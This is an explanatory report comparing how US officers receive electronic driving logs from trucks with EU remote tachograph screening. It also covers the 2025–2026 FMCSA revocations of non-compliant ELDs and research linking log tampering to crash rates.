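The officer chooses which of the device's transfer methods to use, and the driver then starts the transfer with a single step on the ELD. Companies must give drivers an instruction sheet for this. The sheet is separate from the ELD's manual, which drivers no longer have to keep in the cab under FMCSA's *Rescinding the Requirement for Electronic Logging Device Operator's Manual* (2026).

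### What the driver hands over

The file for a roadside inspection covers the current day and the previous seven days. It is plain text in a format that all ELDs share, so officers need only one program to read it. For each change of duty status, it gives the time, position, miles driven and engine hours. It also lists the trucks the driver used, each login and logout, each time the engine started or stopped, and any malfunctions.

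The file keeps the original version of any entry the driver has edited, so the officer can compare the two. It also includes driving that nobody has claimed. If a truck moves while no driver is logged in, the ELD records the trip under an account called "Unidentified Driver". If a driver reached the 11-hour limit, logged out and drove for two more hours, the officer would find 11 hours under the driver's name, immediately followed by two unclaimed hours in the same truck. An EU officer looking for the same trick has to compare the driver card with the vehicle unit.

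Officials investigating a company can ask for the logs of particular drivers or vehicles over any part of the six-month retention period. FMCSA's *When creating an electronic logging device (ELD) file* (2022) gives 30 days of logs as an example. The six months run from the day the company receives a log, and drivers have 13 days to submit one. The company must produce the logs electronically on request, although a company with several offices may have more time.

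### The four routes

FMCSA's *ELD Data Transfer Requirements*, an instruction sheet for device makers, names web services as the agency's preferred method. Together with the agency's guidance for drivers, FMCSA's *ELD Data Transfer* (2018), it gives the following sequence:

1. The officer gives the driver a routing code, which will let the officer find the file later.
2. The driver enters the code and starts the transfer. The ELD sends the file to an FMCSA server, along with the code and a digital certificate that identifies the device's maker.
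3. The server checks that FMCSA's register lists the device, then checks the file for errors.
4. If the server finds none, it passes the file on, and the officer's software retrieves it and draws the log as a graph. If it finds errors, it sends a list of them back to the ELD.

With email, the ELD attaches the file to an encrypted message that carries the officer's routing code. The maker has already programmed in the address, which is FMCSA's, not the officer's. FMCSA's system decrypts the message, checks the maker's signature and the file, and replies with a confirmation or a list of errors. FMCSA defended email in 2015 against the charge that it duplicated web services, arguing that officers could use it without going through government systems. The agency's later instructions tell makers not to send files directly to officers, so email no longer has that advantage.

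With Bluetooth, the driver makes the ELD visible to the officer's laptop, and the driver and officer exchange a code to pair the two machines. The ELD then sends the file to the same FMCSA web service over the laptop's internet connection, so the file travels to a federal server and back even though the laptop may be only a few metres from the truck. Garmin, a maker of navigation equipment, had asked FMCSA to allow a direct transfer when the officer's laptop could not get online. FMCSA now tells ELD makers that Bluetooth is not meant for direct transfers.

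Only USB avoids the network altogether. The officer unlocks an encrypted memory stick and connects it to the ELD. Before saving anything, the ELD compares a text file on the stick with a copy that FMCSA gave the maker, and prompts the driver to log in again. The driver then saves the log to the stick, and the officer takes it back to the laptop, where software checks the file on the spot. FMCSA (2017) confirmed that the stick does its own encryption, so the ELD does not need to.

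| Route | Truck needs its own connection | Officer needs a connection | FMCSA's systems must be working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bluetooth | No | Yes | Yes |
| USB | No | No | No |

At a site with no coverage, an officer can receive a file only if the truck has an ELD with local transfer and the officer's agency accepts USB. If FMCSA's systems failed, the same would be true nationwide.

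### When no file arrives

If one method of transfer fails, the officer may try another or use the ELD's display or printout instead, according to FMCSA (2022). The display or printout must show the same eight days, including a graph of each day's duty status. An officer must be able to read the display without climbing into the cab, so a driver who uses a phone as an ELD can pass it out of the window. Under the 2018 guidance, an ELD that could not send its data still complied with the rule as long as the driver could show the log.

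The officer gets less this way, because software cannot add up hours shown on a phone and the officer has no copy once the driver leaves. Before FMCSA issued the rule, the California Highway Patrol warned that if an ELD had no printer, officers would have to wait for a faxed copy or take enforcement action without one.

To catch faults before an inspection, each ELD must check that its transfer methods work at least every seven days. After a failed check, it must test itself daily, and if the next three checks also fail, it must report a malfunction. The driver then has 24 hours to notify the company in writing, and the company has eight days to fix the fault.

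Under these time limits, a truck could drive for 19 days without being able to send its log, even if everyone met the deadlines. If transfer stopped working just after a successful check, the ELD might take seven days to detect the failure and three more to report a malfunction, and the company could take nine more to fix it. The ELD would normally still keep the log, since a driver should switch to paper only if the ELD has stopped recording hours accurately.

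The check may also miss some faults. Two ELD suppliers, Omnitracs and BigRoad, pointed out during the consultation that a device cannot fully test a transfer unless something receives it. Omnitracs argued that an ELD would need a second radio to test Bluetooth properly. FMCSA kept the requirement but let manufacturers choose the method, and the check may include manual steps by the driver. An ELD could pass by showing that it can send a file, even if an officer's laptop could not receive it.

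### Why FMCSA settled on two options

The argument over wireless transfer began before the present mandate. In 2011, while FMCSA was preparing to apply its earlier rule for companies with serious violations, Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Opts for Wireless Web-Based Transmission of Electronic Logs* described a cable between the recorder and the inspector's laptop as the simplest solution. A wireless link required agreement on security, protocols and how to display the data. After meeting hauliers, enforcement officials and suppliers, the agency chose a web-based system. The recorder would send its log by satellite to the supplier's server, and the inspector would reach it through a server run by FMCSA. Enforcement officials objected that some inspectors had no wireless connection and that all of them would need a back-up when the network was down.

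In 2014, FMCSA tried to accommodate everyone by proposing to allow seven combinations of six technologies, including TransferJet, a very short-range radio link, and printed QR codes. No one who commented on these two thought they were practical. Omnitracs estimated that a typical driver would have to present between six and well over 30 QR codes, which the officer would have to scan in the right order. FMCSA dropped both and grouped the other four into today's two options.

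The local option addresses two complaints about a purely wireless system, coverage and cost. A rural transit operator told FMCSA that many areas had neither internet nor mobile reception. The agency replied that such areas were shrinking but still existed, and that drivers there could use USB, Bluetooth, a display or a printout. Bluetooth works there only if the officer has a connection. J.B. Hunt, a large haulier, and two equipment suppliers supported USB partly because it involved no monthly communication fees. *Clarification on ELD connectivity requirements* (2016), published in the trucking magazine CCJ, explained that small operators could avoid a monthly subscription by buying an ELD with only Bluetooth and a USB port.

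Two methods were required within each option because states differed in what they would accept. Some had security rules that stopped officers from plugging USB devices into their computers. CCJ cited Tom Cuthbertson of Omnitracs as saying that each state would accept one telematics method and one local method. For example, one state might choose email and USB, while its neighbour chose web services and Bluetooth. A truck with local transfer would use USB in the first state and Bluetooth in the second. Every compliant ELD would therefore have exactly one method in common with each state. If only one method had been required per device, a truck with USB alone could not have sent its log in the second state.

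The plan works only if every state accepts a local method. EROAD, a supplier of telematics ELDs, writes that some states accept web services but neither USB nor Bluetooth, because of security restrictions. EROAD has a commercial reason to mention this, but its account fits what FMCSA knew about USB in 2015. In such a state, a driver who chose a local ELD to save on a subscription has to show the officer the display or a printout. Officers there also cannot transfer the data electronically without a network.

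Bluetooth's short range also limits its use at roadside inspections. Eclipse Software Systems told FMCSA that Bluetooth typically reaches about 30 feet, but that many officers keep their laptops in patrol cars parked behind a 52-foot trailer. FMCSA acknowledged Bluetooth's limitations but kept it because it considered the technology widely used and reliable.

### How transfers have gone

Before the mandate, officers had an easier way to receive logs. With the older automatic recorders, a driver could email a complete PDF of the log to the officer, who could read it in the patrol car when the weather was bad. The new system replaced this with the routing code and a text file that the officer must fetch from FMCSA. In February 2018, Kerri Wirachowsky of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets common standards for roadside inspection, said that most inspectors had not yet used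 the system enough to be comfortable with it. FleetOwner's *Transfer 'mechanism' for ELD data remains a sticking point* (2018) reports that most planned to use web services, and that Wirachowsky had not heard of anyone using USB or local transfer.

The consequences of a failed transfer were also unclear. In April 2018, when officers began ordering drivers without a required ELD off the road, CVSA learned that some inspectors did not know when a failed transfer justified the same order. Trimble, an ELD supplier, blames the confusion on a CVSA bulletin that went to more than 12,000 inspectors and contained one sentence on data transfer. Later that year Annette Sandberg, a former head of FMCSA, said much of the trouble with ELDs came from poor-quality devices and uneven knowledge among police, according to FleetOwner's *ELD problems continue across country* (2018).

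By September 2019, officers were receiving 35,000 files a month and 80 per cent of transfers succeeded, according to figures that Joe DeLorenzo, FMCSA's chief enforcement officer, gave at an industry conference (Beach, 2019, *ELD Violations Are Down, But Drivers Still Making Simple Mistakes*). These figures imply almost 9,000 failed transfers a month. An ELD's inability to transfer the log was among the violations that inspectors cited most often. DeLorenzo advised making sure that drivers knew how to transfer it, which suggests that some of the failures were human error, but the overall rate does not separate these from faulty devices, poor coverage or problems at FMCSA's end. He also told Heavy Duty Trucking that an inspection takes much longer if the driver cannot send the file easily.

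Most inspections in 2019 probably involved no transfer. FMCSA's *Hours-of-Service Compliance Improves with ELD Rollout* counts about 2.27 million driver inspections between April and late 2018, or roughly 300,000 a month. If the monthly rate was similar a year later, officers attempted a transfer in about one inspection in seven. Many of the other drivers would have had older recorders, which remained legal until December 2019, or would not have been required to use an ELD.

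Some officers also preferred the screen. Overdrive's *FMCSA on ELDs and enforcement* describes a Tennessee sergeant who looked through the log on a driver's phone and did not ask for a file. The driver had finished a 34-hour break three hours earlier, which had reset the weekly total, so the sergeant could quickly see that the driver was well within the limits. The sergeant would have had more reason to want the file and the software if the driver had been near the end of a 70-hour week.

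The design has changed little since. In *Electronic Logging Device Revisions* (2022), FMCSA asked the public whether it should revise the technical requirements, including those for data transfer. The agency's 2026 agenda includes a proposal for new specifications, but FleetOwner's *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda* reports little progress since the 2022 request.

### The case for transfer on demand

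The US design is strong because it gives the officer the full record while the driver is still there. Neither a radio reading nor a periodic download does this. The officer can add up eight days of driving during the stop and ask the driver about any gaps. If the total is over the limit, the driver may not drive again until the rules allow it, which protects other road users right away.

The system also works with ordinary equipment. The file can travel over a phone's mobile connection or on a memory stick, so there is no need for a special transmitter, antenna or roadside reader. FMCSA estimated that new enforcement equipment would cost about $1 million a year nationwide. Officers can use the system on every truck with an ELD as soon as they have the software, whereas a European reader gets no data from a tachograph that predates the radio link.

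Authorities receive no data until an official asks for it. This limits what the government can learn about drivers whom no officer has stopped, which matters in an industry where drivers have gone to court over electronic monitoring.

### The case against

The officer depends on the company's equipment for the evidence. In Europe, an officer can insert a control card and copy the data from the vehicle unit, which signs the data with its own secret key. In the United States, the ELD compiles the file, and FMCSA lets it pass through the provider's servers. An emailed file carries the device maker's signature, which shows which maker's system sent it but cannot show that the log is unchanged since the truck recorded it.

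Before the rule took effect, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted every ELD to store the eight days itself, ready for immediate transfer, and warned against any unnecessary intermediary between the device and the officer. The file contains check values that reveal accidental damage and careless edits, but the group doubted that they would stop a determined cheat. A provider has to be able to calculate these values to produce a valid file, so a dishonest one could change a log and recalculate them. FMCSA also relies on makers to certify their own devices, and in November 2026 it removed 121 devices from its register, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026).

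The officer also has to stop the truck before learning anything from its log. According to DeLorenzo's figures, 1.3 per cent of driver inspections found a violation of the hours rules in December 2017, and 0.57 per cent did in June 2019. At the later rate, officers inspected about 175 drivers for each one with a violation. The other 174 stops may still have been useful, since an inspection can also cover the driver's licence and the state of the truck, but stopping trucks is a slow way to find tired drivers.

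Violations may have fallen because drivers were keeping to the limits more often, as DeLorenzo believed, or because some had learned to produce logs that looked legal. DeLorenzo said that FMCSA had seen no matching fall in false-log violations, many of which he attributed to drivers misapplying the rules. An officer who receives all eight days of a false log still has to find a reason to doubt it.

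## Does remote screening find the vehicles that cheat?

EU lawmakers introduced remote early detection because officers who choose trucks without knowing anything about their logs make many stops for each offender they find. No authority appears to have tested whether it helps by publishing a comparison of the offences in trucks its officers chose by radio with those in trucks they stopped at random, although officers in Germany alone have taken well over a million readings. The available evidence comes from technical tests, announcements of trials, counts of readings and officers' impressions.

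### Tests of the radio link

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), hired Q-Free, a maker of short-range radio equipment, to check the technical specification by building a prototype. The prototype worked in tests, according to the JRC's *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017), but the JRC's summary gives no read rate. The 99 per cent in the Commission's workshop test is a standard that each antenna has to meet, not the share of passing trucks that replied.

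Engineers have since studied interference, because some wi-fi equipment also uses the 5.8 GHz range. CEN (2024), a European standards body, specified how to measure whether wi-fi disturbs toll systems and remote tachograph readings. The tests take place in anechoic chambers, rooms that absorb stray radio waves, and don't account for weather or the effects of mounting the equipment on a vehicle. The JRC hosted two weeks of DSRC tests at Ispra, Italy, in August 2024. CEN (2026) presents the results in a draft technical report, including how the direction and bandwidth of an interfering signal affect the link.

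All this work concerns whether the data can be received. To learn whether the data identify offenders, someone has to read data remotely from trucks in ordinary use and then inspect those trucks.

### The British trial

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) began remotely reading the tachographs of trucks on the road in August 2022. Transport Operator's *Remote tacho monitoring launched on British roads* (2022) reports that the agency had previously bought no readers, but that enough vehicles now had smart tachographs to make a trial worthwhile. DVSA started with six readers and planned to add more if they proved successful. A spokesman said a reading was "an indication of possible wrongdoing", not evidence of a crime.

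The agency moved the readers around the country to gauge compliance in different regions and let more staff use them. Caroline Hicks, its head of regulatory services, said DVSA would compile a complete overview of its analysis when the trial ended, which it expected in April 2023 (Transport Operator, *DVSA issues update on remote tacho monitoring trial*). DVSA does not appear to have published that overview.

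DVSA's later documents don't supply the missing results. In its 2023–24 business plan, DVSA still listed tachograph sensors among the equipment it was trialling. In its 2024–25 annual report, it called remote reading "a targeting tool" and said it was working with manufacturers to increase its use, but gave no results. A year later, DVSA described its enforcement against commercial vehicles without mentioning remote tachograph readings.

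That last report does describe progress with another way of choosing trucks to stop, a risk score for each operator. In 2025–26, roadside teams using these scores stopped more high-risk vehicles than low-risk ones for the first time. But the number of serious defects and traffic offences that DVSA detected through targeting fell from 31,824 to 28,837. DVSA does not report these totals as a share of vehicles inspected, so they are not hit rates, and they include mechanical defects that no tachograph would record.

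### Readings without hit rates

Germany has published the largest counts of remote readings. Its Federal Office for Logistics and Mobility (BALM) took 750,000 in 2023 and a million between January and October 2024, trans.info reports. The monthly average rose from about 62,500 to 100,000. BALM says it stops vehicles only on concrete suspicion of an offence, but the figures do not include how many vehicles it stopped or how many of those drivers had broken a rule. If officers followed that policy strictly, they would also have no random stops to compare with the targeted ones.

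Italian police demonstrated remote screening to journalists on the A1 motorway between Florence and Bologna, checking up to 80 trucks in 20 minutes, according to trans.info's *80 trucks checked in 20 minutes. Southern European services test new equipment*. A police commander said that officers could now analyse dozens of vehicles in the time they previously needed to check one. The method saves time, but a remote reading covers much less than an inspection.

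The closest thing to a comparison comes from Continental, which supplies one of the readers. Its software marks each item green or red and sounds an alarm when it suggests stopping the truck. Continental wrote in the European Labour Authority's *DSRC-RP Technology for Remote Enforcement of Smart Tachograph* (2025) that no quantitative assessment was available yet, but that enforcers had told the company they generally found more infringements, particularly the most serious kinds, in vehicles they stopped after a reading.

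This is plausible, because one of the warnings is for driving without a valid card, which is itself a likely offence. But Continental has a commercial interest in the result, and some of the extra infringements could come from officers searching harder after seeing a red light than they would at a routine stop.

An unbiased trial would be fairly easy to run. Officers would stop some trucks because of their readings and others at random. Colleagues who did not know why each truck had been stopped would then inspect them all in the same way. If the true offence rates were 24 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, a hundred trucks in each would normally be enough to show the difference. The authority could delete the readings within three hours, as EU law requires, and keep only the totals.

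### Who has readers, and which trucks can reply

EU states had to equip their inspectors with readers by 19 August 2024. On that day, Hungary's police had none and Lithuania's inspectorate expected its first early the next year, according to trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024). Finland had about one reader per control station and the Catalan police had eight. Poland had been using readers since November 2021. Spain's transport ministry gave the Civil Guard 30 readers in October 2024. In February 2025, BALM announced that it had introduced remote checks throughout Germany. There seems to be no published total of the readers in use across the EU in 2025 or 2026.

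Some countries are now adding fixed equipment. *Remote Tachograph Monitoring System* (Scubla, 2023) describes an Italian design by Movyon, part of the motorway group Autostrade per l'Italia. A reader on a gantry above the road checks passing trucks systematically, a camera photographs them, and police receive the results in a mobile app. A single patrol can then stop the suspect trucks at a parking area further on.

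Poland opened its first fixed station in March 2026 at Wola Dębińska, on national road 94. It has since added two on the S7 expressway between Kraków and Warsaw, one for each direction, according to Interia Motoryzacja's *Nowa pułapka na kierowców ciężarówek. Zdalna kontrola działa na trasie S7*. The stations alert inspectors automatically. Mobile readers are still more common in Poland. A fixed station can keep reading trucks when no patrol is on duty, but somebody still has to be there to stop them, and regular drivers will soon learn where the station is.

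The share of trucks that can reply is also uncertain. Mariusz Bukowski, the chief road transport inspector for the Małopolska region, told the Polish news agency PAP that the stations can read vehicles first registered since mid-June 2019, and that these are the majority on Polish roads, but he did not give a percentage. Retrofitting should have raised the share, because trans.info's *Dutch transport inspectors test tech for reading smart tachographs remotely* gives December 2024 as the deadline for fitting smart tachographs to existing vehicles. But operators may keep first-generation digital tachographs for domestic transport, so a reader on a local road will probably get fewer replies than one on an international route.

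The new rules for vans have added another group of vehicles that send no data to remote screening. About a third of vans in international haulage had no smart tachograph when it became compulsory for them in July 2026, according to Auto24's *Треть автоперевозчиков рискуют получить штрафы из-за новых правил ЕС* (2026), though this is a news site's estimate and may be rough.

### A worked example

Measured rates are not available, but invented ones can show what screening could achieve and what would limit it. Suppose that 10,000 trucks pass a reader, that 5 per cent of them have manipulated tachographs, and that the signal flags 60 per cent of those trucks. Suppose it also flags 10 per cent of the others, perhaps because of a power cut or a faulty sensor.

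The signal flags 300 of the 500 manipulated trucks and 950 of the other 9,500 trucks, so 24 per cent of the 1,250 flagged trucks are manipulated. An officer who stops only flagged trucks finds a manipulated one about once in every four stops, compared with once in every 20 when stopping trucks at random. Of the 8,750 unflagged trucks, 200 are manipulated, or about 2.3 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes some of them in turn.

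| Assumption | Flagged trucks per 10,000 | Manipulated share of flagged trucks | Manipulated share of unflagged trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,250 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Stricter criteria: signal flags 30% of manipulated trucks and 1% of others | 245 | 61% | 3.6% |
| Manipulation is rarer: 0.5% of trucks | 1,025 | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Cheats adapt: signal flags only 20% of manipulated trucks | 1,050 | 9.5% | 4.5% |

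With stricter criteria, officers waste fewer stops but miss 350 manipulated trucks instead of 200. If manipulation is rare, nearly all flagged trucks are unmanipulated, even though the signal works just as well as before. The last row is the most worrying because companies that learn what triggers a warning will try to avoid it. If the signal flagged only 10 per cent of manipulated trucks, the same share as for unmanipulated ones, choosing trucks by radio would be no better than choosing them at random.

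Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In slides from a 2021 event, DVSA listed 113,934 roadside encounters and 38 tachograph fraud devices, about one per 3,000 encounters. Officers probably did not search every vehicle for a device, and they will have missed some, so the real share could be much higher. If the share were one in 3,000, and the signal flagged 60 per cent of the trucks with devices and 10 per cent of the rest, only about one flagged truck in 500 would have a device. Officers might still find other offences in the other flagged trucks, such as driving without a card.

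Trucks that cannot reply to a remote query further reduce the share of offenders that screening finds. If 30 per cent of trucks have no radio and manipulation is just as common among them, a signal that flags 60 per cent of offenders among trucks that can reply flags only 42 per cent of all offenders.

### Why random checks remain

In the original example, a team that can inspect 100 trucks a day would find 24 manipulated ones by stopping only flagged trucks. If it used 20 of those inspections on randomly chosen trucks instead, it would find about 20. That is about four fewer a day, but the 200 manipulated trucks that the signal misses would still face some risk of inspection.

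Random stops also let the authority measure how well the signal works. They show that 5 per cent of all trucks are manipulated. The signal flags 12.5 per cent of trucks at the readers, and inspections show that 24 per cent of those are manipulated. So 3 per cent of all trucks are both flagged and manipulated, which means the signal flags three in every five manipulated trucks. An authority that stopped only flagged trucks would know the 24 per cent figure but not how many manipulated trucks the signal missed.

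The random sample has to be fairly large to give a precise estimate. If officers inspected 1,000 unflagged trucks, they would expect to find about 23 manipulated ones, but they could easily find 15 or 30 by chance.

### What the tachograph has not noticed

Better readers would still miss some offenders, because nearly all the warnings, including those for a security breach, a sensor fault or a conflict between two sources of data, depend on the tachograph itself detecting the problem. If it fails to detect tampering, it transmits the same data as a tachograph in a compliant truck. The driving totals from version 2 have the same weakness, since the tachograph calculates them from its own record.

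The signal is therefore likely to work best against carelessness, malfunctions and crude tampering, and could work worst against the companies that put the most effort into cheating. A high hit rate among flagged trucks would not show how well screening finds cheats, because it excludes offenders whose tachographs detected nothing. An officer can catch some of these offenders by seeing a truck move while its reading shows it parked, but only if the false data are being produced at that moment.

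Supporters of remote screening can reply that it was never supposed to work alone, since officers can find such tampering by examining the seals and the motion sensor. But to catch the tampering that screening misses, officers must also stop some trucks with clean readings, for reasons such as a company's poor record, a tip-off or chance. EU law also requires an approved workshop to inspect each tachograph at least every two years, whatever its radio signal shows, though the company knows roughly when that inspection is due.

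Authorities can also look for suspects using data from outside the truck. DVSA (2024) described using Britain's network of number-plate cameras to find "impossible journeys", in which a vehicle travels too far in too little time, and sending officers to intercept it. Suppose two cameras 700 kilometres apart record the same truck eight hours apart. At a steady 90 km/h, the drive takes nearly 7 hours 50 minutes, and a driver alone in the cab must also take 45 minutes of breaks. Unless a camera misread the plate, the driver either exceeded 90 km/h or cut the breaks short. Officers can conclude this even if the tachograph shows a legal day. In 2024–25, DVSA expanded a trial of this kind of enforcement and used it to identify speed-limiter breaches and drivers' hours offences.

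## Who controls the record before an inspector sees it?

Number-plate cameras help officers partly because neither the driver nor the haulage company controls them. By contrast, several people handle a driving log, or the equipment that produces it, before an officer reads it, and some of them may gain from changing it. In the EU, public authorities decide who may make, install and repair that equipment. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own devices, and the log may pass through a provider's servers before reaching the officer.

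### Type approval and self-certification

A company that wants to sell a tachograph in the EU needs type approval from a national authority, and the EU's tachograph regulation requires three certificates for that approval. For the functional certificate, the authority tests whether the model meets the technical requirements. For the security certificate, a recognised body assesses how well the model resists attack, under an international scheme called Common Criteria. For the third certificate, a laboratory that answers to the European Commission tests whether the equipment works with other makers' cards and vehicle units.

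National authorities also approve the workshops that calibrate, seal and inspect tachographs. The authorities must audit each workshop's procedures every two years and make unannounced technical checks at a tenth of workshops each year. They must also guard against conflicts of interest, because a workshop that depended on one haulier for its income would have a reason to overlook a device attached to the sensor.

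The maker of an ELD registers it with FMCSA and declares that it meets the technical requirements. FMCSA publishes test procedures, but makers may use their own. Hauliers don't need an approved workshop and can often install an ELD themselves. These arrangements keep the devices cheap and let makers release new software quickly. A tachograph maker that changes its software, by contrast, may have to go back to the authorities.

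| Question | EU tachograph | US ELD |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the model before sale? | National authority and laboratories | The maker |
| Who installs it? | Approved workshop | Often the haulier or driver |
| Who establishes the driver's identity? | National authority, by issuing a card | Haulier, by creating an account |
| Where is the original log? | In the vehicle unit and on the driver card | In the vehicle, on a server, or both |
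| Who could rewrite a stored log and still produce a valid file? | Only someone with the unit's secret key | The provider |

The last row matters most for an inspector. The EU system also relies on makers' honesty, because they control production of the units and their secret keys, but a maker does not normally handle a truck's log after selling the unit.

### How people cheat with tachographs

In Europe, the vehicle unit signs its data, so people who cheat falsify the data before it is signed, using a magnet, a hidden device on the sensor or a colleague's card. Blocking the sensor is riskier with smart tachographs, because the sensor's signal may not match the satellite positions.

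Reliable figures for the whole EU are hard to find. Britain uses the same kind of tachograph, and DVSA's 2021 figures work out to one fraud device per 3,000 roadside encounters. International Roadcheck, a three-day campaign that CVSA organises across North America each year, provides a rough American comparison. In May 2026, Roadcheck inspectors ordered drivers off the road 146 times for ELD tampering, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports 54,575 inspections, or one such order per 374 inspections.

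That is eight times the British rate, but tampering may not be eight times as common. The British figure counts only physical devices, not borrowed cards. The Roadcheck inspectors had made ELD tampering a priority that year and could look for it in the log without taking equipment apart.

The methods also differ in how many trucks one person can affect. Somebody has to fit a device to each truck or find a second card for each driver, and an officer who stops the truck may find the device or the card. An ELD provider can change many customers' logs from an office and leave nothing in the cab. But investigators who examine the provider's systems may also learn about many fleets, while finding a magnet gives them evidence about only one truck.

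### FMCSA's removals in 2025 and 2026

The US mandate was supposed to replace paper logs, often called "comic books" in the trade, with something harder to falsify. FMCSA's main sanction against a non-compliant device is to remove it from the register. FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) reports that the agency did so 38 times in 2025, over 80 per cent more than in 2024.

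CCJ's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025) reports that in early December 2025 the agency also overhauled how it vets devices, to block non-compliant ones before they reach the register. In *Securing Our Roads* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation, FMCSA's parent department, attributes the overhaul to "bad actors" who were using fraudulent ELDs to break the hours rules.

Vetting new applicants could not catch devices already on the register, and FMCSA kept removing some of these in small batches. It revoked nine on 12 February 2026 and 14 more in a later batch (FreightWaves, *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown*, 2026). It removed another 12 on 20 May, bringing the total since January 2025 to 79 by CDLLife's count (*Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs*, 2026). It revoked ten more in July (FleetOwner, *FMCSA revokes 10 ELDs and gives carriers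 60 days to replace devices*, 2026) and five in August (FleetOwner, *Five electronic logging devices removed from FMCSA registry over compliance issues*, 2026).

On 12 November 2026, FMCSA revoked 121 devices and providers withdrew another 12. Lockridge (2026) reports in *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* that the agency had never removed so many at one time. The earlier batches from January 2025 to August 2026 totaled 94 devices.

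FMCSA alleges that some providers ran a support line that haulage companies could call to erase driving time and insert false rest periods while their trucks were on the road. Others allegedly uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour, which made the driving time look shorter. Driving 780 miles at 65 miles per hour takes 12 hours, one more than the limit. A log that shows the same distance at 130 miles per hour records only six hours, so the trip looks legal to anyone who checks only the hours.

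Before the November action, drivers had described something similar in sworn statements about a 200-truck fleet. They said the fleet's ELD came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026).

The ELD rule lets people correct entries, but the device must keep the original and must not let anyone change automatically recorded driving time to rest. A provider that controls the software can ignore both requirements. Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA's annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026) describes logs in which someone had hidden driving time without leaving any sign of an edit. An officer reading such a log has no earlier version to compare it with.

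FMCSA has not accused every provider of the 121 revoked devices of fraud, so the number of revocations is not a count of fraud cases. An FMCSA notice about an earlier batch of four gives only a general ground, that the devices failed to meet the rule's minimum requirements. That ground could cover both a device that can't transfer files and one whose provider sells false rest periods.

FleetOwner reports that companies have 60 days to replace a revoked device, so the deadline for the November batch is 11 January 2027. After that, officers may order drivers who still use one off the road. Before the deadline, some drivers return to paper logs. A driver who bought a registered device in good faith may have to pay for a new one.

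### The same software under different names

A company that replaces a revoked ELD within the 60-day deadline may end up with the same software under another brand name. The National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA) found that many ELDs sold under different brand names have the same underlying software, and its director of cybersecurity warns that dozens of registered devices may share platforms (Wilkens, 2026, *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*). If FMCSA revokes one brand because of a fault in the shared software, the fault remains in every other brand that uses it.

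Common ownership can cause the same problem, because someone who can register several devices can have one revoked and keep operating the others. CCJ reports that two of the 12 devices FMCSA revoked in May 2026 shared an address and owners with a third device, which court documents linked to the alleged cheating at the 200-truck fleet.

When brands share software, the register lists more names than independent designs, and counting names may also overstate the number of separate offenders. Some of those brands may still be honest. A small firm may license a platform and run an honest support desk under its own name, while another uses the same editing tools to sell extra driving hours. FMCSA could find related products more easily if it required each provider to declare its owners and the source of its software.

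Type approval would not remove this risk. Few companies make tachographs, so a flaw in one approved model could affect a large share of Europe's trucks. Its advantage is that an authority knows which units belong to each model it has approved, so it knows which ones to check when someone finds a flaw.

### Tampering and crashes

In December 2026, CVSA published a study of whether haulage companies that tamper with ELDs are also less safe in other ways. Its researchers used US inspection data from Roadcheck, held on 12–14 May, to separate companies cited for ELD tampering from those that were not, then compared the two groups' crash records and inspection results over two years (Lockridge 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*).

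The cited companies had an estimated crash rate 55.7 per cent higher than the others. Inspectors had also ordered their drivers off the road more than twice as often (7.31 per cent against 3.42 per cent), according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). The cited companies' vehicles also failed inspections more often.

CVSA warns that these are associations. Tampering could cause crashes by letting tired drivers stay on the road. But a company willing to falsify logs may also neglect its brakes, hire inexperienced drivers or set impossible delivery times, any of which could raise its crash rate even if its logs were accurate. The higher failure rate for vehicles suggests that tiredness does not explain all of the difference, because a driver's hours have little to do with the condition of the truck.

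The order of events is also unclear. Inspectors recorded the tampering in May 2026, but the crash records cover two years, so some crashes may have happened before the company began tampering or before it started using the device.

If tampering caused the entire difference, ending it would cut the cited companies' crash rate by about 36 per cent. That is the largest effect these figures could support, and the true effect is probably smaller. But the comparison group includes companies that tampered without being caught, and if they also crash more often, the real gap is wider than the figures show.

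The cited companies' higher rate for drivers may partly reflect the tampering citations that put them in that group. Since 1 April 2026, a driver whose log is false because of ELD tampering must stop driving, as Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) reports. If the two-year records include the Roadcheck inspections, those citations raise the rate, especially for small companies with few inspections. The crash rate does not have this problem.

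The cited group is also probably small, since inspectors issued only 146 tampering orders across North America. Inspectors may also have skewed the group by searching hardest in the logs of companies they already distrusted.

CVSA's result is still useful for deciding whom to inspect, because an agency can visit companies with tampering citations first without knowing why they crash more often. But a citation alone does not establish whether the driver, the company or the provider changed the log, so the study cannot show where the protection failed.

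The much larger count of false logs can't either. Inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for falsified driving records in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. Some of these come from drivers who misunderstand the rules, for instance by claiming an exemption that doesn't apply to them.

### What the industry wants to change

Within days of the November removals, the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, published six recommendations from a working group on ELD fraud. The main one is that an independent body should certify each device, as already happens in Canada. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of the six fairly quickly without new regulations. The plan also calls for better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers.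 Certified devices would face continuing reviews as technology changes, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026).

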